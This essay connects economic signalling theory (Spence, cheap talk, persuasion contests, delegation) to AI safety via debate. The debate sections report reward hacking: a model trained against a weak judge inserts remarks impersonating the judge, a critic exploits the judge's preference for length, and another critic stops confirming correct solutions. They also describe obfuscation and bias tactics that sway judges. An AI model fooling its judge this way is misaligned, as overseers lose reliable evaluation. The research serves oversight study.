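In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how employers could learn about applicants from a diploma even if education taught nothing useful. Suppose able workers produce 2 units of value, others produce 1, and employers cannot tell them apart. A year of education costs able workers 0.5 and the others 1, because the others find it harder. Employers pay 2 to applicants with a diploma and 1 to the rest.

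A diploma then raises pay by 1. If it takes a year and a half, it costs an able worker 0.75 and anyone else 1.5, so only able workers get one, and employers are right to rely on it. The result is the same for any length between one and two years. Spence's condition is that the signal costs less for the people it describes truthfully, by enough that they gain from sending it and others do not.

The arrangement can be wasteful. Even if a diploma takes only a year, every able worker spends 0.5 on something that produces nothing. Suppose that two thirds of workers are able. Without diplomas, employers would pay everyone the average output, 1.67. With diplomas, able workers keep 1.5 after paying for their education and the others get 1, so both groups are worse off. But an able worker who skipped the diploma would get only 1, so none can gain by skipping it alone.

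The biologist Amotz Zahavi thought that this kind of waste made signals honest. According to his handicap principle, a peacock's train is a reliable sign of quality because it is a burden to the peacock. In later models, honesty depends instead on how the burden differs between senders. The extra burden of a stronger signal has to be greater than the reward for senders who would be lying, and smaller than the reward for the others. Honest senders might then bear no burden, or even enjoy sending the signal.

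Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the two theories on 196 students in Budapest. Senders of high or low quality chose a weak or a strong signal, and receivers then decided whether to give them a resource worth 1,200 forints. Receivers did best by giving it only to high-quality senders. The table shows three of the nine sets of costs, in forints.

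| Low-quality sender's cost: weak, strong | High-quality sender's cost: weak, strong | Handicap principle predicts | Cost-difference theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 100, 100 | Honesty | No honesty |
| 0, 1,500 | −300, −100 | No honesty | Honesty |
| 0, 1,500 | −100, 100 | Honesty | Honesty |

In the middle row, high-quality senders earn 100 forints by sending the strong signal and would earn 300 by sending the weak one. The strong signal is still worthwhile because they give up 200 to gain 1,200. A low-quality sender would have to pay 1,500 for the same 1,200. Számadó and colleagues found that these differences affected the reliability of communication far more than the price honest senders paid. Honesty was very high even when honest senders earned money from the strong signal.

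*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* reaches the same conclusion by recalculating classic models of courtship and of young animals' begging. A listener should therefore ask what a liar would lose by sending the signal, not how expensive it looks. A warranty can be a good signal because it costs a manufacturer little if its cars seldom break down.

### Does communication need common interests?

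Davis, who used the firefly example, argues in another essay that communication needs either common interests or signals that cost some senders more than others. A gazelle would like to tell a cheetah, "Don't tire yourself out chasing me". Every gazelle would send that message if it took no effort, so cheetahs would have no reason to learn the language. But a healthy gazelle can leap stiff-legged higher than a weak or injured one, so a cheetah can learn something about a gazelle's condition from its leap.

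Such signals are wasteful, and it is hard to imagine building a grammar out of them. Davis therefore relies on Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom's point that only departures from the convention need to be costly. If people punish liars, honest speech need not be costly. This is the same idea as a lying cost, and Davis notes that it works better for claims that people can check.

Davis also claims that no language could consist mostly of lies, because nobody could learn what its words meant. One reader replied with a case in which people name a rock's true colour 40% of the time and otherwise choose a false one at random. If there are ten equally likely colours, hearing "red" raises the probability of red from 10% to 40%, although most of the statements are false. This refutes the claim as worded, but the lies in this case are random, whereas a sender who wants a certain response will usually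 choose lies that produce it.

Another reader thought communication was less fragile than Davis suggested, because lying works less well as more people do it. A third agreed that this pressure against lying exists but pointed to the faulty seals on the space shuttle Challenger and to Lysenko's false biology in the Soviet Union, where the correction came through disaster.

Davis's claim is false as a strict rule, because some of Godfrey-Smith and Martínez's games have informative equilibria with free signals and no common interest on either of their measures. The listener's gain can be tiny, though. In one of these games, the listener averages 5.00 by ignoring the signals and 5.05 in an informative equilibrium, but would average 7.33 by seeing the state.

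Neither condition requires interests to match completely. The commentary *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* disputes the biologist Beecher's suggestion that language could evolve only without conflicts of interest. Humans cooperate unusually well with strangers but still have plenty of conflicts, and cooperation and language probably evolved together.

### A second adviser

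A client who distrusts one adviser can ask another. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) showed that the benefit depends on the direction of the second adviser's bias. In the model, both advisers know the exact quality, and the second hears what the first said.

Suppose both advisers want an investment 0.04 higher than is wise, and the client invests the lower of the two figures they give. If the quality is 0.60, the first adviser can say "0.64". The second could lower the figure by reporting less, but also wants 0.64 and so repeats it. Krishna and Morgan proved that no other way of interpreting the reports solves this problem. When both advisers are biased in the same direction, the client can do no better than to consult only the less biased one.

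The result depends on the advisers speaking in turn. If they reported at the same time, investing the lower of their two figures could keep them honest, because neither could raise the investment by exaggerating alone. But both would gain by agreeing beforehand to exaggerate.

Suppose the second adviser wants the client to invest 0.04 less than is wise. The client invests the first adviser's figure unless the second objects, in which case the client subtracts 0.08. The quality is again 0.60, so the second adviser's ideal investment is 0.56.

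| First adviser's figure | Investment if the second objects | Does the second gain by objecting? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.52 | No, both are 0.04 from the ideal |
| 0.64 | 0.56 | Yes |
| 0.72 | 0.64 | Yes |

A small exaggeration backfires on the first adviser, but a large one succeeds, because the second adviser's objection to "0.72" brings the investment to exactly 0.64. Krishna and Morgan proved that one statement from each adviser can never reveal everything, although consulting two opposed advisers is always better than consulting one. Full revelation becomes possible if the advisers can continue the debate and rebut each other.

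A listener can learn more from rival senders when the decision has several parts. Suppose a city must set spending on schools and roads. One adviser wants to spend 2 million too much on each, and another wants to move 2 million from roads to schools. The first has no reason to lie about how much more schools need than roads, and the second has no reason to lie about the total. The city can work out both amounts from the difference and the total. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that this works however large the biases are, as long as they do not fall along the same line.

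The proof assumes that the right amounts can take any value. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) showed that full revelation can fail if the possible values are limited and the biases are large. The method also gives each adviser sole control of one part of the answer, so an adviser's honest mistake directly affects the decision.

### Rivals who supply evidence

Competition can be more powerful when senders produce evidence instead of just talking. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminated 60 of 100 defendants, 30 of whom were guilty, and the judge was only just willing to convict them. A defence lawyer who wants acquittals and can order further tests could prove that one of the 60 is guilty. That would leave 29 guilty people among the other 59, so their probability of guilt would fall just below 50% and the judge would acquit all 59.

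The prosecutor could answer with another test. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, showed that such a contest can settle only where no sender would gain by adding evidence. While the judge is unsure, some further test would help the defence if the judge is inclined to convict, or the prosecutor if the judge is inclined to acquit. The contest therefore settles only when the judge has complete information, which leads to 30 convictions, all correct.

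Adding a second prosecutor would change nothing, because neither prosecutor would want to disturb the first investigation. The result also requires that every sender can add any evidence to what the others have presented. If rivals can run only certain separate tests, more competition may leave the listener knowing less.

Wanting opposite outcomes is therefore not enough to keep rival senders accurate. When El and Zou trained language models to win over audiences, a gain for one message was a loss for the other, but neither sender could challenge the other's message. Rivals who can't challenge each other compete only to be more appealing.

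### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue, with one winner and one loser, before a human judge who could not answer the question alone. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said only experiments could settle whether this holds in a given setting.

Their example of counting primes shows how a judge might settle a question too hard to answer directly. Alice states how many primes are below a million, and how many of them are below half a million. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge does only some addition and one check, but Alice can win only if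 her total is right.

Debate needs some final fact that the judge can verify, so two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a hidden coin landed heads. In a small experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal.

In 2020 Barnes described a way for a liar to escape. A debater can break a false claim into parts so difficult that neither side can find the faulty one, even if both know that it exists. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules to prevent this. Bob now only estimates the probability that each part is true, and Alice has to choose an estimate and show that it is too high or too low. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins. The drawback is that Bob can also defeat correct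 arguments if small changes in the probabilities of their parts would overturn the conclusion. (Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected an error in the original theorem, which had defined this sensitivity wrongly.)

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a topic support her claim, and lists 66 that she says do. If most don't, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of catching her. Eleven such checks would catch her more than 95% of the time.

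If Alice lists only 50 papers, a single false example could overturn her claim, and checking one paper at random would find it only 2% of the time. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts.

Bob's chance of catching Alice shrinks if each paper needs its own debate. After three levels it is 1/64, so he needs about 190 attempts to catch her 95% of the time. That is still far fewer than the 970,299 claims at the bottom of the full tree. Li and colleagues proved that honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. They also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and recording the answers.

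### Judges who make mistakes

These proofs assume that the judge answers the last, simple question correctly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between two statements before and after the debate, and the share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one assigned answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

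Part of this contrast comes from the two groups' different starting points. Accuracy after the debate was only 9 points higher than after the single adviser, and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Weighting and combining several judges' votes raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Language models were less consistent judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% with debate, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Carro and colleagues found no comparable benefit for models in most settings.

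Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style could sway human judges. They had 369 people read debates about detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or early framing of the case. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right.

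The researchers kept only manipulations that had changed at least one language model's verdict, so the figure shows what such tactics can do but not how often debaters would find them. Only 30% of participants could tell which side was using one. Those who could were less likely to choose that side (48% compared with 63%).

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the difference could come from the stories rather than the order.

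Debate can help most when the alternative is to train a model against a judge it has learned to fool. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its final answer. Without an opponent, the trained model learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its answers. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined.

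In other runs, the same model also played a critic, which earned whatever the solver lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

The critic also exploited the judge's preference for length. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but made subtle errors harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that players will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also trained a critic to persuade the judge of the correct verdict, but it improved only slowly, and being right helped it less than Irving and colleagues had hoped.

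In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, the critic improved the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale. It had no effect in the other two.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. In these tests, further rounds of debate added nothing to one good critique.

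### Letting the adviser decide

A client can also stop asking for advice and let the adviser choose the investment. The adviser then invests 0.64 when the quality is 0.60, and the client loses b² every time. Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that delegating the decision can be better than keeping it and listening to cheap talk.

When the bias b is small, the listener loses roughly b/3 from cheap talk and b² from delegation, because a small bias makes advice much vaguer but changes the adviser's own choices only slightly.

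The client can reduce the loss further by setting a maximum. Bengt Holmström studied limits of this kind in his work on delegation. If b is at most 0.5, the best maximum in this example is 1 − b, which gives an average loss of b² − 4b³/3. The table compares the client's average losses.

| Bias | Listen to cheap talk | Let the adviser decide | Let the adviser decide, up to 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
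| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.0121 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

Unlimited delegation is better than cheap talk until the bias reaches about 0.29. Beyond that, the client does better to ignore the adviser and invest 0.5. Delegating to an adviser on commission is no more useful than asking them for advice.

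Delegation works only if the client cannot reverse the adviser's decision. A client who sees the adviser invest 0.64 can work out that the quality is 0.60 and will want to correct the investment. If the adviser expects a correction, the investment becomes just another message. The adviser then has the same reason to exaggerate as before, and the client can no longer infer the exact quality from the investment.

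### Not trying to convince

In 2022 the essayist Valentine proposed a remedy that does change the sender's aim. His argument starts from Goodhart's law. Someone who wants to lose weight for their health may start weighing themselves before drinking anything in the morning, and then drink less because that lowers the reading. Focusing on the reading has made it a worse guide to their health. Valentine argued that the same thing happens when people try to look trustworthy.

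In Valentine's main example, a seller knows that a used car is good. The seller can show the buyer a mechanic's report, act friendly and work to overcome each doubt. But a dishonest seller would do all of this too, so the effort makes the buyer suspicious. Valentine recommends that the seller answer questions honestly and stop trying to convince the buyer. He claims that this is "almost strictly more effective", though he calls the argument a fuzzy conjecture and offers his anecdotes only as illustrations.

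Suppose that half of used cars are good and that everyone selling a good one takes the relaxed approach. If a quarter of those selling bad cars imitate it, a buyer who sees the relaxed approach should, by Bayes' rule, raise the probability that the car is good from 50% to 80%. If they all imitate it, the probability stays at 50%, because the approach no longer distinguishes good cars from bad ones.

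A relaxed manner is easy to copy. Letting the buyer choose a mechanic is harder to copy, because a seller with a bad car would probably lose the sale. So the approach can work, but for Spence's reason, which is that the signal is harder to send for a seller with a bad car than for one with a good car. Where the signal is equally easy for both, an honest seller who stops trying to convince may lose the buyer. Valentine accepts this risk, saying that one has to be willing to let the other person conclude the worst.

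Some evidence suggests that sincerity can show in an argument. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that language models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior views. The questions were subjective, however, so the advantage was tied to the models' beliefs rather than to the truth.

A sender who stops trying to convince also won't necessarily choose the most accurate message. In the simplest Goodhart model, even the most persuasive message was far more accurate on average than a random one. A seller who stopped caring about the buyer's response and had no other basis for choosing what to say would therefore be less accurate than one who tried to persuade. Valentine's seller is more accurate only because the seller answers from knowledge of the car.

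Several readers objected. One argued that honesty is a disadvantage because an honest person has to be good and also look good, while a dishonest person only has to look good. This is right if looking good takes the same effort for both. Another said that a seller who answers openly is still signalling, and has become better at it. Valentine agreed that it looks this way from outside, but said he was describing how it feels from inside, and that thinking of answering openly as a signalling strategy makes it more likely to fail.

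A third reader compared the advice to the way upper-class people avoid showing off because it would suggest that they had something to prove. Appearing not to try then becomes a signal, and the competition starts again. Valentine thought this was a good point and compared the problem to statistics students confusing independence with negative correlation. He wanted people's behaviour to be independent of the impression it makes, but they might instead avoid whatever looks like an attempt to impress.

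Others asked about politeness and clothes, which people choose partly for their effect. Valentine, who was in Mexico, said that speaking Spanish to a shopkeeper seemed fine, although he did it to affect the listener, and admitted that he could not say exactly where the difference lay. One answer, based on the distinction between response and accuracy, is that speaking Spanish helps the shopkeeper understand whatever Valentine says, true or false, and does not favour one belief over another.

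The advice can help only senders who are free to choose their aim. A dealer who keeps whichever salespeople sell the most cars selects for the buyer's response, even if none of the salespeople tries to convince anyone. In some of Kenton and colleagues' training runs, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because its reward came from persuading the judge that the solver was wrong.
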